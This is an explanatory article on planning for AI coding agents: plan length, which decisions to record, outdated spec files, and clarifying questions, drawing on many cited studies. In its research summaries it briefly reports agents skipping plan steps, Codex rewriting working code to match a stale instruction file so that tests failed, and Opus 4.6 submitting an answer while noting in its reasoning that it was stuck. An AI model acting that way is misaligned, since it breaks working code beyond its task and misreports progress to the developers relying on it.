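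That result is expected, since a plan is a small part of the tokens the agent reads and writes. It has little bearing on reviewers, because the outcome the engineer reported was usage. According to the unsigned article, Claude Code also recorded the length of each plan and whether the user approved it, but the engineer's comment gives no rejection rates for the four versions. Even if users had approved shorter plans more often, the reason could have been that those plans were clearer or that they gave people less to object to.

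The engineer added that a plan has two purposes, to keep the model on track and to give the user confidence in what it is about to do. The strictest version seems to have served the first at the expense of the second. Plan D for the password reset, with six rules and five steps, fits easily into 40 lines, so the limit alone wouldn't have reduced its coverage. The order of deletion is more worrying, because a model that must cut sentences before file paths will tend to turn plan D into plan B.

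### Reading now or repairing later

People who favour planning accept that reading a plan takes time, but they expect it to save more time later. In *How I Use Claude Code*, Tane (2026) describes always approving a written plan before letting the agent write code, and credits this with preventing wasted effort. Anthropic's training course similarly argues that changing direction before any code exists only means editing a document.

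Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* said that when they asked the agent to fix a mistake in finished code, they had to review everything again, because the agent might have changed other parts too. One concluded that "it's better to have a design up front compared to making code changes later". Another had let an agent work unsupervised and found that it made an important technical decision in one part of the project, then forgot it hours later and made a different one elsewhere. A written decision would have given both parts the same rule.

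The researchers interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The interviews show why people put effort into plans, but nobody timed the reviews or the repairs.

Much of the disagreement between these developers and Zaninotto is about whether reading the plan replaces some reading of the code or adds to it. Some of the tool makers whom Agarwal and colleagues interviewed felt less strain because they now reviewed a concise spec instead of the code. Several tool users felt more strain because the long specs that agents wrote were hard to read. One participant doubted that spec-driven development saved any time, since verifying the code still took as many hours.

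Reviewing the plan can safely replace reviewing the code only if the agent follows the plan. Several developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* assumed during the final review that it had, and judged the agent's work by how good the plan had looked. Agents sometimes skip steps and reinterpret requirements, so reviewers still have to check the code, though checking it against a short list of rules can save time.

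Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) built a plan mode for Microsoft Excel and tested it with 24 regular spreadsheet users in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, the one controlled experiment that compares planning first with starting at once. Each person did one task with the plan mode and one with an agent that started working immediately. The tasks were to create a household budget or a personal schedule, or to choose a holiday or a film from a large table of data. The plan mode first asked clarifying questions and then presented a plan of at most seven one-sentence steps, with no low-level technical detail.

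| Average per task | Plan mode | Starting at once |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10.4 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Conversation turns | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Turns spent refining the spreadsheet | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| New requirements raised after seeing the agent's edits | 10% | 35% |
| New requirements raised in answer to clarifying questions | 37% | 1% |
| New requirements raised after reading the plan | 7% | – |

Planning reduced repair, as its supporters claim, but it took 1.6 minutes longer overall, and the finished spreadsheets had much the same features in either mode. Participants preferred the plan mode on nearly all the questions about creativity and collaboration, perhaps partly because they received a longer introduction to it. The researchers work for Microsoft, which has since added plan mode to Excel.

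Reading the plan contributed less than answering the questions. Of the 24 participants, 10 changed the first plan they saw and two edited it directly, although 14 praised the option to do so. These plans were about as short as a plan can be, so length can't explain why most people didn't change them. Some probably had nothing to change because their answers had already shaped the plan.

The experiment is a weak test of the claim about later repair. A household budget takes ten minutes to make, and its owner can see most mistakes by looking at it. In software, people may not notice an unwanted choice until months later, after other code depends on it, so an early objection could save many more than 0.8 turns.

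Reading a plan saves time overall if the reading takes less time than the chance of catching a bad choice multiplied by the time its repair would take. If a plan takes 15 minutes to read and the reviewer has a one-in-five chance of catching a bad choice, the average repair has to take more than 75 minutes. For the set of files that takes 65 minutes to read, the average repair has to take more than five hours at the same odds. If the longer text also makes the reviewer half as likely to notice the bad choice, it has to take almost 11 hours.

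Few mistakes in a small feature take 11 hours to repair. For some decisions in the password reset, though, the harm done before the repair matters more than the repair time. A developer can quickly change a link that never expires to one that lasts 30 minutes, but by then an attacker may have used an old email to get into someone's account.

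## Choosing which decisions to write into the plan

A plan short enough for people to read closely can't include every decision, so its author has to choose. The choice takes three steps:

1. List the open decisions. Ask an agent what the text leaves open, then have two agents build from the same text and compare what their software does.
2. For each decision, ask whether the existing code already answers it, how costly a wrong choice would be to undo, and whether anyone would notice.
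3. Write the decision down if the chance of a wrong guess times the cost of repairing it is greater than the time it takes to write and read the line.

The questions in step 2 supply the estimates for step 3. If the code already holds the answer, a wrong guess is less likely. A mistake takes more work to repair if it is hard to undo or if nobody notices it for months.

### Listing the open decisions

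The easiest way to list open decisions is to ask an agent. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), agents that checked software against its specification before seeing the code raised at least one open question in 91.1% of runs. They were less reliable at raising any particular question. The paper deliberately left five points open in the specification of a document service. In 7 of 10 runs, agents asked whether "case-insensitive" also applied to letters outside the basic English alphabet, and in 8 of 10 they asked whether an empty idempotency key (a label that lets a server recognise a repeated request) was valid. None asked about an administrator role.

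Comparing two implementations can reveal ambiguities that an agent wouldn't think to ask about. Monperrus (2026), in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, suggests giving one specification to two engineers or two independent language models and checking whether the results agree on everything visible from outside, such as commands and output formats. If they differ, the specification allowed both readings. The idea comes from N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program so that a fault in one version stands out against the others. Monperrus offers the test as a heuristic and did not try it.

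For the password reset, a developer could give plan B to two agents in separate copies of the repository and run the same script against both results. The script would open a reset link twice, open another after two hours, request a link for an address without an account, and check whether the reset logs out a browser that was already logged in. If one version accepts the two-hour-old link and the other rejects it, the plan doesn't settle the link lifetime. The script would also have to check the database, because hashed and unhashed reset tokens behave the same from outside.

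The two builds cost little because nobody has to keep them. In *Context-Augmented Code Generation*, Dillon and Varanasi (2026) paid $4.13 for Claude Code to attempt eight small web features, or about 50 cents each. The developer's time costs more, though an agent can save some of that time by writing the script and listing the differences.

Researchers have found gaps in specifications by comparing implementations. In *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026), language models looked for places where the specifications of mobile-network protocols were incomplete or unclear. The researchers then tested two independently built implementations, which behaved differently in 60 groups of cases across six protocols. One specification, for instance, has no rule for a message about a session that is no longer active. *Jas* (2026) describes a similar check on five parallel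 versions of one program. *Ambiguity Detection and Elimination in Automated Executable Process Modeling* (2026) generates several business-process models from one description and compares them in simulation.

*Measuring What a Specification Determines* (Grynets, Kostetskyi and Lyashkevych, 2026) is the closest test of the method on specifications for AI agents. Three language models and a conventional conversion tool moved three sample databases from Oracle to PostgreSQL, another database system. This exposed twelve gaps in the specification, three of which led to errors that PostgreSQL rejected. Reviewers had not spotted these three by reading. Each of the three mistakes was made by only one implementer and fixed by adding a single rule.

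A difference between two versions shows that the plan left a decision open, but agreement doesn't prove that the plan settled it. In a larger test on 75 pieces of database code, Grynets and colleagues' three models agreed on 83.1% of decisions with no specification and on 83.8% with the full one. The specification did help their code load without errors (88.0% against 60.0%), but nearly all the agreement came from defaults the models already shared. A developer can check for this by also giving two agents only the one-line request. If they choose the same link lifetime from plan A as from plan B, the plan didn't cause that choice, and the developer still has to decide whether the lifetime is acceptable.

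Shared habits can also be harmful. None of the six portals in Datadog Security Labs' experiment restricted documents to their owners, so comparing any two would not have revealed this problem. The comparison might still have helped indirectly, because only some of the portals checked ownership before deleting a document, and a developer who noticed that difference would probably have asked who was allowed to read documents.

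Monperrus also proposes going through the generated code and checking whether the specification describes each error condition and each call to an outside service. This can uncover a choice that both agents made in the same way, such as a one-hour link lifetime, but not something both left out. If neither agent ends old sessions after a reset, no line of code shows that decision, so a person has to think of it.

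### What the existing code already answers

An agent is much less likely to guess wrong if it can find the answer in the repository. Dillon and Varanasi tested this with a sample web application and a set of rules for a fictional team. They asked Claude Code to build each feature, such as a data export button, three times and checked whether the code followed the two or three rules that applied. In their abstract, they report that the agent followed 100% of the decisions visible in the code and 0% to 33% of those that needed knowledge of the product, though their results for individual decisions don't divide as clearly.

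| Could the agent see the decision in the code? | Number of decisions | How often Claude Code followed them |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 8 | Five always, one half the time, two never |
| Partly | 2 | Each a third of the time |
| No | 2 | Never |

The visible decisions that the agent never followed were to put tests next to the code and to use the project's usual database library. It wrote no tests, and the scorers weren't certain about the library. "Near 100%" therefore overstates how often the agent followed visible decisions, although it clearly followed them more often than the rest.

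The partly visible decisions are the easiest to misjudge when writing a plan. The application had a function that logs data exports for security audits, but nothing in the code indicated that the team required it. When Dillon and Varanasi asked for a bulk-delete feature that logged its actions, the agent used a different logging function from the code. Someone who knew that the right function existed might have assumed that the agent would find it. The agent could have done so, but it had no way to know that the other function was unacceptable.

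Dillon and Varanasi both work at Brief, whose product they were evaluating. Brief stores a team's decisions and supplies them to the agent, and with it compliance rose from 46% to 95% of the available points. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the stored decisions, because the product also had the agent write a specification with acceptance criteria before coding and consult Brief during the work. Dillon and Varanasi acknowledge that an ordinary planning step might have closed some of the gap. They also chose rules that the code didn't show or gave a misleading impression of, and scored the agent on the same rules that Brief supplied.

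The 0% for invisible decisions follows almost by definition. One of those rules required new features to go through PostHog, a service for switching features on and off, which appeared nowhere in the code. Even a better model couldn't guess that. An agent adding a password reset has the same problem if only the support team knows that customers' email often arrives an hour late.

In *AfterVibe*, Paltenghi and Chandra (2026) measured how little an agent needs to be told. They took 72 code changes that developers at Meta, where both authors work, had made by talking to a coding agent. For each change, a model read the conversation and the finished code and wrote a specification, leaving out file names, identifiers and code unless they were essential and the next agent couldn't discover them. That agent, which hadn't seen the conversation or the finished code, then rebuilt the change from the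 specification and the repository as it was before the change.

The versions rebuilt from specifications averaged 5.06 out of 6 on a scale that combined tests, checks of specific behaviours and a comparison with the original. Those rebuilt from the developers' own summaries of their changes averaged 4.23. In one case, the developer's summary of a cleanup program described the general approach well but omitted two rules: the program must count records it fails to read separately from those it fails to delete, and it may skip a customer only when two lists are both empty. The version rebuilt from the summary got both rules wrong, while the one rebuilt from the specification passed every check.

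Shortening the specifications lowered the score only slightly. The standard versions had about 7,000 characters, compared with about 42,000 in the code changes. Versions of about 2,100 characters scored 4.81, compared with 4.87 in one of the repeat runs with the standard versions. Specifications of about 11,800 characters that kept the implementation detail scored 5.55. But they contained 62.6% of the distinctive names and values in the original code, and the largest gain was on the comparison with that code, so some of the improvement probably came from copying.

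The study is good evidence that an agent can work out build settings, naming conventions and module structure by itself. It is weaker evidence about plans, because the model wrote each specification after seeing the finished code and knew which facts had turned out to matter. Only 54.4% of the rebuilds passed all three measures. Paltenghi and Chandra also compared rebuilds made from the same specification, and found that the text of pairs that both failed was almost as similar as that of pairs that both passed (0.856 against 0.888 on a scale from 0 to 1). Similar text doesn't prove identical behaviour, but this result is another reason not to trust two agents just because they agree.

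An agent can also fail to act on a rule that is in the code. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (Alves, Politowski and Montandon, 2026), Claude Code moved 12 features of a shopping-mall management system from Visual Basic 6, a discontinued language, to C#. The agent had the complete old code for each feature and worked without human help. It failed to reproduce 100 of the 331 business rules and database operations, and 94 of those were missing from the new code.

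The agent did well on explicit rules in well-organised files and badly on rules hidden in forms, optional settings or database filters. In the purchasing feature, for example, the old program emailed the managers responsible for a request, and the request stayed pending until they approved it. The new program saved the request and never notified anyone. Moving a whole feature in one attempt is harder than adding a small one, and large features did worse (47% equivalent) than small ones (92%).

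A reviewer can handle all of these cases by asking the agent to point to whatever in the repository settles an open decision. If the agent names one consistent pattern, the plan can leave the decision out. If it finds two patterns, or a function without any sign that the team requires it, the decision is still open and belongs in the plan. A rule that exists only in an old form or a setting should also get a line, because an agent may well miss it.

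### Undoing a wrong choice and noticing it

Wang and Liu (2026) propose in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* that a plan's level of detail should depend on how ambiguous the request is, how much the change affects, how hard it is to reverse, and how easily someone can verify it. They present this as a hypothesis and have not tested it.

The size of a code change is a poor guide to how hard the choice behind it is to undo. In the running example, an order system gives the status `cancelled` both to orders that customers cancelled and to orders that lapsed because nobody paid. The company wants a separate status, `expired`, for the second group. The code change looks small, with one new value and a few conditions. But the old records may not show why each order closed, so no later change to the code can reliably sort them. A customer's payment may also arrive after the order has expired,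 and somebody has to decide what happens then.

Decisions about what to store, delete or send outside the company are usually the hardest to reverse. Some other mistakes, such as a reset link that never expires, are easy to fix in the code, but someone may exploit them first.

Mistakes also do more damage when they stay hidden. In Dillon and Varanasi's application, an export without the required audit log works for every user, so the company might not find out until its next security audit, when other features may depend on the faulty export. By contrast, anyone who looks at the diff can see a misplaced file.

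The table applies the three questions to the password reset in a project that already uses one mail library and has clear conventions for files and names, but has never had a reset feature.

| Decision | Does the code answer it? | Undoing a wrong choice | Who would notice? | Write it down? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link lifetime | No | Easy to change, but someone may have used an old link | Probably nobody | Yes |
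| Single use | No | Same | Probably nobody | Yes |
| Reply for an unknown address | Perhaps, on the login page | Easy to change, but a leaked list stays leaked | An attacker | Yes |
| Request limit | Only if other forms have one | Easy | Whoever gets the flood of emails | Yes |
| Storage of reset tokens | Passwords may set a pattern | Moderate, but nobody can recall a stolen copy | Probably nobody | Yes |
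| Old sessions | No | Moderate | A user whose intruder stays logged in | Yes |
| Mail library | Yes | Moderate, with a new licence check | An auditor | Yes, unless the agent names the existing one |
| Table layout | Partly | Easy while reset tokens are short-lived | The next developer | No |
| File placement | Yes | Easy | Anyone reading the diff | No |
| Function names | Yes | Easy | Anyone reading the diff | No |

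The same questions could lead to different answers in another project. For example, if the company must keep a permanent record of every password reset for its auditors, the table layout becomes much harder to change and belongs in the plan.

### A rule of thumb with numbers

A decision is worth writing down when:

chance of a wrong guess × cost of repair > time to write and read the line

The numbers below are invented to show how the rule works. Suppose the agent guesses wrong on 30% of consequential decisions, and each wrong guess takes 120 minutes to find and repair. On other decisions, it guesses wrong 20% of the time, and the repair takes 3 minutes. Each line of the plan takes 2 minutes to write and read.

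Leaving a consequential decision open then adds 0.3 × 120 = 36 minutes on average, so spending 2 minutes on a line is well worth it. Leaving one of the others open adds 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 minutes, so a line about a function name takes more than three times as long as the time it saves. The table counts one line for each decision that a plan settles.

| Plan | Repairing wrong guesses | Writing and reading | Total |
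|---|---|---|---|
| A: one-line request | 7 × 36 + 3 × 0.6 = 253.8 min | 0 min | About 254 min |
| B: steps, files and names | 6 × 36 = 216 min | 8 min | 224 min |
| C: six behaviour rules | 36 + 3 × 0.6 = 37.8 min | 12 min | About 50 min |
| D: B and C together | 0 min | 20 min | 20 min |
| C plus a line on the mail library | 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 min | 14 min | About 16 min |

Plan B saves only 30 minutes compared with writing no plan, all from the line about the mail library. Adding the same line to plan C saves 34 minutes. Plan D is nearly as good as plan C with the extra line, because three unnecessary lines waste only about 4 minutes.

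The calculation so far assumes that every written line is right, but some are wrong from the start. In *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026), an agent wrote a detailed specification for a change to a large codebase, then repeatedly compared it with the real code. It took fourteen rounds, averaging 35 minutes each, and about 85 corrections before a round found nothing new. The number of affected files it listed grew from 110 to 160. Grynets and colleagues also found a rule in their own specification whose example led the models to write ten invalid declarations, compared with none when they worked without the specification.

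Suppose that 10% of the consequential lines are wrong, and that each wrong line takes 120 minutes to repair if the reader misses it. Suppose also that the reader misses 10% of the wrong lines in the short plan and 40% in the exhaustive plan, where the same lines sit among many others.

| Plan | Total before | Overlooked errors | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| C plus the library line | 15.8 min | 7 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 120 = 8.4 min | About 24 min |
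| D | 20 min | 7 × 0.1 × 0.4 × 120 = 33.6 min | About 54 min |

The exhaustive plan now costs more than twice as much as the short one, mainly because the extra text makes mistakes harder to spot. The exhaustive plan still costs far less than plan A.

This result depends heavily on the 40% miss rate. Plan D has only about ten lines, and few readers would miss that much in it. The rate better fits a plan with the same content spread over several pages, which would also take longer to read. If readers miss 10% of the errors in both plans, plan D takes about 28 minutes and the two are almost equal.

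Other assumptions could also change the ranking:

- If errors that readers overlook don't matter, plan D wins once a wrong guess on a minor decision takes more than 10 minutes to repair. With the 40% figure, it takes 52 minutes.
- Plan A wins if a wrong guess on a consequential decision takes less than about 7 minutes to repair, which may be true of demo code that someone will delete next week.
- Plan A also wins if the agent almost never guesses wrong. With the original repair cost, its error rate on consequential decisions would have to fall below about 3%. An agent could achieve that on choices the code clearly answers, but not on a rule that exists only in somebody's head.

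The 120 minutes cover only the time to find and repair a mistake, not the harm an attacker might do first, so the figure understates the risk of leaving the security decisions open. The calculation also leaves out the time to find the open decisions. If that took half an hour, the total for plan C with the library line would be about 54 minutes, still far below the 254 minutes for plan A.

Finally, the calculation assumes that the agent follows every line. Grynets and colleagues gave two models the same rule about data types in different places in a long document. The models followed it in 42% of cases when it was in the main table of rules, in 23% when it was in a paragraph at the end, and in 34% when it was in both places. Without the rule, they produced the same result in 19% of cases. Nearly all the difference came from one of the models, so the exact percentages probably won't carry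 over. But the models didn't follow the rule more often when it was repeated than when it was only in the table, and a long document gives an author more chances to put a rule where it has little effect.

The wording matters too. One rule in Grynets and colleagues' specification listed several options without choosing one, and agreement between the models on that point fell from 89% without the specification to 52% with it. "Links expire after a suitable time, such as 30 minutes or a day" would take as long to read as "A reset link works for 30 minutes" but leave the expiry time almost entirely open.

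### When the code changes and the text doesn't

Unless the team deletes a plan or spec after the task, it can go out of date, and later agents may read it as an instruction. Plan B's reference to `services/password_reset.py` becomes wrong when someone moves the file, but the rule that a link works for 30 minutes stays true when developers reorganise the code. More than half of public specs name particular pieces of code, so this risk is common.

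*The Spec Growth Engine* (2026) describes how a spec and its code usually come to differ. A developer changes the code, puts off updating the spec and never returns to it. The tests still pass because they check the code, and nothing compares the code with the spec.

Two experiments have measured what agents then do, though both used instruction files rather than plans. Instruction files such as `AGENTS.md` and `CLAUDE.md` hold general guidance for a project, and the agent reads them at the start of every session. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) took three outdated lines from real projects and gave agents 22 small bugs to fix. In each of the 732 runs, the agent had an outdated line, its corrected version, or neither.

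One line gave the command for running a set of tests in a folder that the developers had since moved. Agents ran it in 78 of 80 runs. Because they also shortened the command's output in a way that hid the error, the failed command often appeared to have succeeded. In 19 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 40 runs with the outdated line, its first check of the repair ran no tests. The model eventually recovered, but it needed about two more tool calls than with the correct command, a third more. Agents fixed nearly every bug with either version of the line, but none corrected the file, so the next agent would have the same problem.

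Outdated lines had different effects. Agents never used a wrong code location, because their tasks didn't need it. They used an outdated procedure for adding a component in about two thirds of runs, with no measurable increase in tool calls. A few extra calls cost only cents per task. The greater danger is that an agent runs a test command that executes no tests and treats it as a successful check.

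Conventions caused more problems than paths. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects whose instruction files asked for one convention while all the code used another, such as `print` instead of the project's logging system. Claude Code and Codex each added a feature to every project twice. The agents followed the outdated file rather than the code in 90.1% of the choices.

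Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs and usually followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote the existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those. Xu and Wu suggest that models give the file priority because it reaches them as an instruction, while the code reaches them only as tool output.

Adding one sentence to the user's own instruction file raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4%, and the tests passed in every run. The sentence was an instruction to follow the conventions in the existing code when code and documentation disagree, and to report every inconsistency.

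Xu and Wu tested only conventions, and the sentence that gives the code priority could be harmful if extended to behaviour. If the spec says that a reset link works for 30 minutes and the code lets it work forever, the code is probably wrong, and an agent that follows the code would preserve the fault. For implementation detail, the code is normally the better guide to how the project works today. If the code conflicts with a behaviour requirement, the agent should report it and ask. These two policies are easier to apply if the spec separates implementation detail from behaviour requirements.

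Agents also follow outdated specs in ordinary work. *Codified Context* (2026) reports at least two occasions when outdated documents led agents to write code that conflicted with recent changes. In one, a combat spec still named data fields that the developers had replaced, so the agent wrote a damage calculation that used code they had meant to abandon. The project now has a script that checks for code changes without matching spec changes and warns the agent at the start of a session.

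Such a script can't catch a line that was never true. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) traced wrong statements in instruction files back through the projects' histories. Rules about which parts of the code may depend on which were often wrong from the start, typically because they described a design the team was still moving towards. Slightly more of the wrong file paths had been wrong from the start than had gone out of date, so checking each path against the repository when someone writes it would catch many of these errors.

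A team could keep plan C's rules as a lasting spec and discard plan B's steps when the feature is finished. Some implementation detail is still worth maintaining. Sonnet 5.5 needed as many tool calls when Mehtiyev and colleagues deleted the outdated test command as when they left it in, because it had to work out how to run the tests. Correcting the command saved it that work.

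## Having the agent raise open choices before approval

A rule such as "a reset ends every open session" gets into a plan only if somebody thinks of it. Instead of trying to think of every rule, a person can tell the agent to explore the repository, name the choices it would otherwise make alone, and ask about the few that matter. The plan then records the answers and can stay short.

People tend to find it easier to judge a choice than to come up with one. In Kumar and colleagues' Excel experiment, clarifying questions brought out far more new requirements than reading the plan did. But questions help only if the agent asks the right ones, and agents still miss many of them.

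### What an answer is worth

A question is worth asking if the loss it is likely to prevent exceeds the cost of answering it:

value of asking = expected loss without the answer − cost of asking

The expected loss is the chance of a wrong choice times the loss it would cause, as in the rule of thumb for writing decisions down. The formula assumes that the answer is right and removes the whole loss. Decision theorists call the maximum saving from such an answer the expected value of perfect information, and Rao and Daumé used the idea in 2018 to rank clarifying questions.

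As an example with invented numbers, suppose there is a 70% chance that the company wants a password reset to end every open session, and a 30% chance that it wants people to stay logged in on their other devices. If the agent wrongly leaves sessions open, finding and fixing the mistake takes 120 minutes. If it wrongly ends them, a few users complain and the fix takes 20 minutes.

| What the agent does without asking | Company wants sessions ended (70%) | Company wants them kept (30%) | Expected loss |
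|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves sessions open | 120 min | 0 min | 84 min |
| Ends all sessions | 0 min | 20 min | 6 min |

How much the question helps depends on what the agent would have done without it. If answering takes 2 minutes, the question saves 82 minutes when the agent would have left the sessions open, but only 4 minutes when it would have ended them. In the second case, the agent could instead end the sessions and say so in one line of the plan. A safe default stated in the plan replaces many questions, but agents don't always choose one. For example, in one of Datadog Security Labs' portals, old login tokens still worked after a password reset.

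The time a question saves depends on when the agent asks it, too. Before approval, the person is already thinking about the task. After approval, they may be doing something else, and answering could take 15 minutes, including the time to get back into the problem. The question would then still save 69 minutes if the agent was about to leave the sessions open, but waste 9 minutes if it was about to end them.

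An agent can't know these numbers, but it can estimate them roughly. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has the agent rate from 0 to 1 how much a request leaves open, and requires it to ask a question once the rating reaches a set threshold. A rating of 0.5 means that the user probably has an unstated preference about at least one choice. The rating reflects the chance of a wrong guess but hardly reflects how much harm it would do, so a choice that could expose accounts may get the same rating as the colour of a button.

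Agents can also avoid asking about things they could look up. Wang and Liu distinguish decisions, which someone with the authority has to make, from facts, which anyone can check, and assumptions, which still need checking. For example, the agent should check the code for the fact of whether the login page already limits repeated requests, but it should ask whether a reset should log people out, because that is a decision.

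### How many gaps agents miss

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues at Scale AI, 2026) tests whether agents know when to ask questions. Annotators removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each of 150 programming tasks and 150 database-query tasks. Of the 1,131 resulting gaps, 42% were missing values, 36% were ambiguous requests and 22% were contradictions. The agent could question a simulated person, a language model that gave out the missing information only when a question targeted one of the gaps.

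The table shows the results on the programming tasks. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts passed. A needless question is one that targeted none of the gaps.

| Model | Solved with all information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it didn't resolve by asking | Needless questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 76.5% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 73.0% | 47.7% |
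| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 63.8% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 65.4% | 73.7% |

The agents did better on database queries. Opus 4.6 resolved 61.2% of the gaps and solved 39.3% of the tasks, compared with 90.7% when it had all the information. The success rates in the paper's text differ slightly from those in its table, but the drop is large in both.

An agent has to resolve every gap to pass, so the success rates make the agents look worse than the share of gaps they missed does. With an average of 3.8 gaps per task, an agent that found each gap 80% of the time would find them all in only about 43% of tasks (0.8^3.8). Trinh and colleagues also chose gaps that nobody could fill by guessing. Many gaps in an ordinary plan have several acceptable answers, so missing two thirds of them would do less harm.

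In a side experiment, Opus 4.6 had to ask its questions from the task description alone, without looking at the database, and it resolved 11% of the gaps in the query tasks instead of 61%. An agent that lists its questions right after reading "add password reset by email" would probably also miss most of the useful ones. Exploring in plan mode helps, but some gaps appear only when new code runs, after the person has approved the plan.

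The reason agents didn't ask also varied by model. The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing, while Opus 4.6 often did. In 45% of its query-task failures that the researchers classed as alignment problems, Opus 4.6 wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. An instruction to ask when unsure might therefore help Opus 4.6 more than the GPT models. The four models are from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

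Letting the model decide whether to ask a question seems to be part of the problem. According to *CONTRA* (2026), plain prompting and Ask-or-Assume, a method by Edwards and Schuster, both do this and often miss necessary questions. The CONTRA method first looks for possible questions, then separately checks whether each is worth asking. With a limit of five questions per task, it had the best balance between missed and needless questions with all four models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5. It also did better than Claude Code, but the tests used small programming problems. A developer can imitate the two steps by telling the agent to list every open choice and then keep only those where a different answer would change what the software does.

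### Training agents to ask better

Agents are bad at asking clarifying questions partly because their training rarely rewards it. *Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (2025) trained a model on examples of unclear problems. The trained model asked questions about 63.6% of the problems that needed them, and 51.9% of its questions were good, more than double the rate of comparable models.

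Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small model, with rewards instead. The model gained 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, so asking raised its expected reward when a question had a better than one-in-four chance of being useful (0.3 × 0.25 = 0.1 × 0.75). A second reward at the end, for the share of gaps found, encouraged it to ask even more. The trained model missed fewer gaps, asked fewer needless questions and solved more tasks. Training on database queries also helped on programming tasks, and vice versa, though each test had only 30 tasks.

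Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) measured how much performance such training recovers. Earlier work such as *Ambig-SWE* (2025) had proposed interaction as a remedy for underspecified software tasks. Vijayvargiya and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite real bug reports from SWE-bench Verified with some information left out. A separate model asked its questions once, before the coding agent started, and GPT-5 answered as the user, drawing on the full report. The table covers 250 bug reports, and its last column shows how much of the performance gap between the shortened and full reports the answers closed.

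| Who asked | Bugs fixed | Questions per bug | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 38% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 69% |
| CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to ask | 36.8% | 3.0 | 75% |
| Nobody, but with the full report | 41.6% | 0 | 100% |

The trained model fixed only three more bugs than GPT-5, which could be chance, but it asked 41% fewer questions. For each model, only about 37% of the questions could be answered from the full report but not from the shortened one. The rest were about things the reporter had already said or probably couldn't know. When the researchers removed the reward for answerable questions, the share of bugs fixed fell to 24.4%, barely higher than with no questions at all.

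Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that people can best answer questions about things they can see or do, such as "Which Python version?" rather than "What is the optimal version?" In the password reset, a support manager could answer "Should someone who is logged in on their phone stay logged in after a reset?" but not "How should the token store handle session invalidation?"

The error message was the most helpful type of information, but only bug reports have one, so that result won't carry over to new features.

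### When the request is one sentence

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested much vaguer requests in *Don't Guess, Just Ask*. Each of their 341 tasks was to build a game, a small app or a website from a request of about 13 tokens, although the full requirements averaged 193 separate points. Six models could ask up to 20 rounds of questions and then had to write a requirements document. GPT-5.6 Sol simulated three kinds of user, based on real conversations with coding agents: an expert who gives precise answers, a vague user who leaves details out, and one who keeps changing their mind.

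Averaged over the three users, 67% to 80% of the questions settled none of the requirements. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate. It typically asked the vague user 14 or 15 questions, and only 8% of them, or about one, settled a requirement. With the expert it stopped after two or three questions, and 36% of them settled a requirement.

Needless questions add to the time it takes to get a useful answer. At 2 minutes per question, the expert spends about 6 minutes per useful answer and the vague user about 25. That may still be worthwhile for a choice like the old sessions, which could waste 84 minutes, but most choices would waste less.

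The questions still improved the documents. Chen and colleagues scored each requirement as 1 if the document covered it, 0 if it left it out and −1 if it contradicted it. The average score rose from 0.21 without questions to 0.49 with them. Direct answers can explain only part of the increase. Even the best model settled just 1.7 requirements per question, so 20 questions would have settled about 34 of the 193, while the increase corresponds to more than 50. The models probably guessed better once the answers showed what kind of software the user wanted. Similarly, learning that a password reset is for a bank could improve an agent's guesses about the link lifetime, the request limit and the old sessions.

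The code improved too. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol built each project from one of three texts:

| Type of project | One-sentence request | Document written without questions | Document written after questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 0.012 | 0.273 | 0.418 |
| Small apps | 0.451 | 0.543 | 0.943 |
| Websites | 0.271 | 0.384 | 0.659 |

Having the agent write out the requirements before coding helped even when nobody answered a question, and answers helped further. The experiment has no scores for code built from the complete requirements, so it doesn't show how close the answers came to making up for the missing ones. GPT-5.6 Sol also simulated the user in a test it took itself, which may have given it an advantage.

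A good question doesn't help if the answer never reaches the plan. GPT-5.6 Sol asked the least productive questions but wrote the best documents, while Gemini 3.1 Pro asked the most productive questions and wrote one of the worst. Claude Code and Codex asked better questions than the same models alone, but with the expert user their documents scored 15% and 24% lower. Chen and colleagues suggest using a plain model for the requirements and a coding agent for the code. Checking that every answer appears in the plan before approving it takes less effort.

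### How Aporia turns questions into a plan

Kasibatla and colleagues built their tool, Aporia, around this kind of questioning. It is an extension for the VS Code editor, and the programmer goes through five steps:

1. The programmer types a goal, such as adding access rules to a page.
2. An agent reads the code and shows yes/no questions, five at a time. Each question comes with arguments for both answers and links to the relevant code.
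3. The programmer answers yes or no, with a comment if they like, or dismisses the question. Each answer goes into the decision bank, a list that stays visible and that the programmer can edit. They can also add decisions that the agent didn't ask about.
4. A second agent writes a group of tests for each decision, with a short summary of what each test checks.
5. When the programmer is satisfied, a third agent writes the code and runs the tests.

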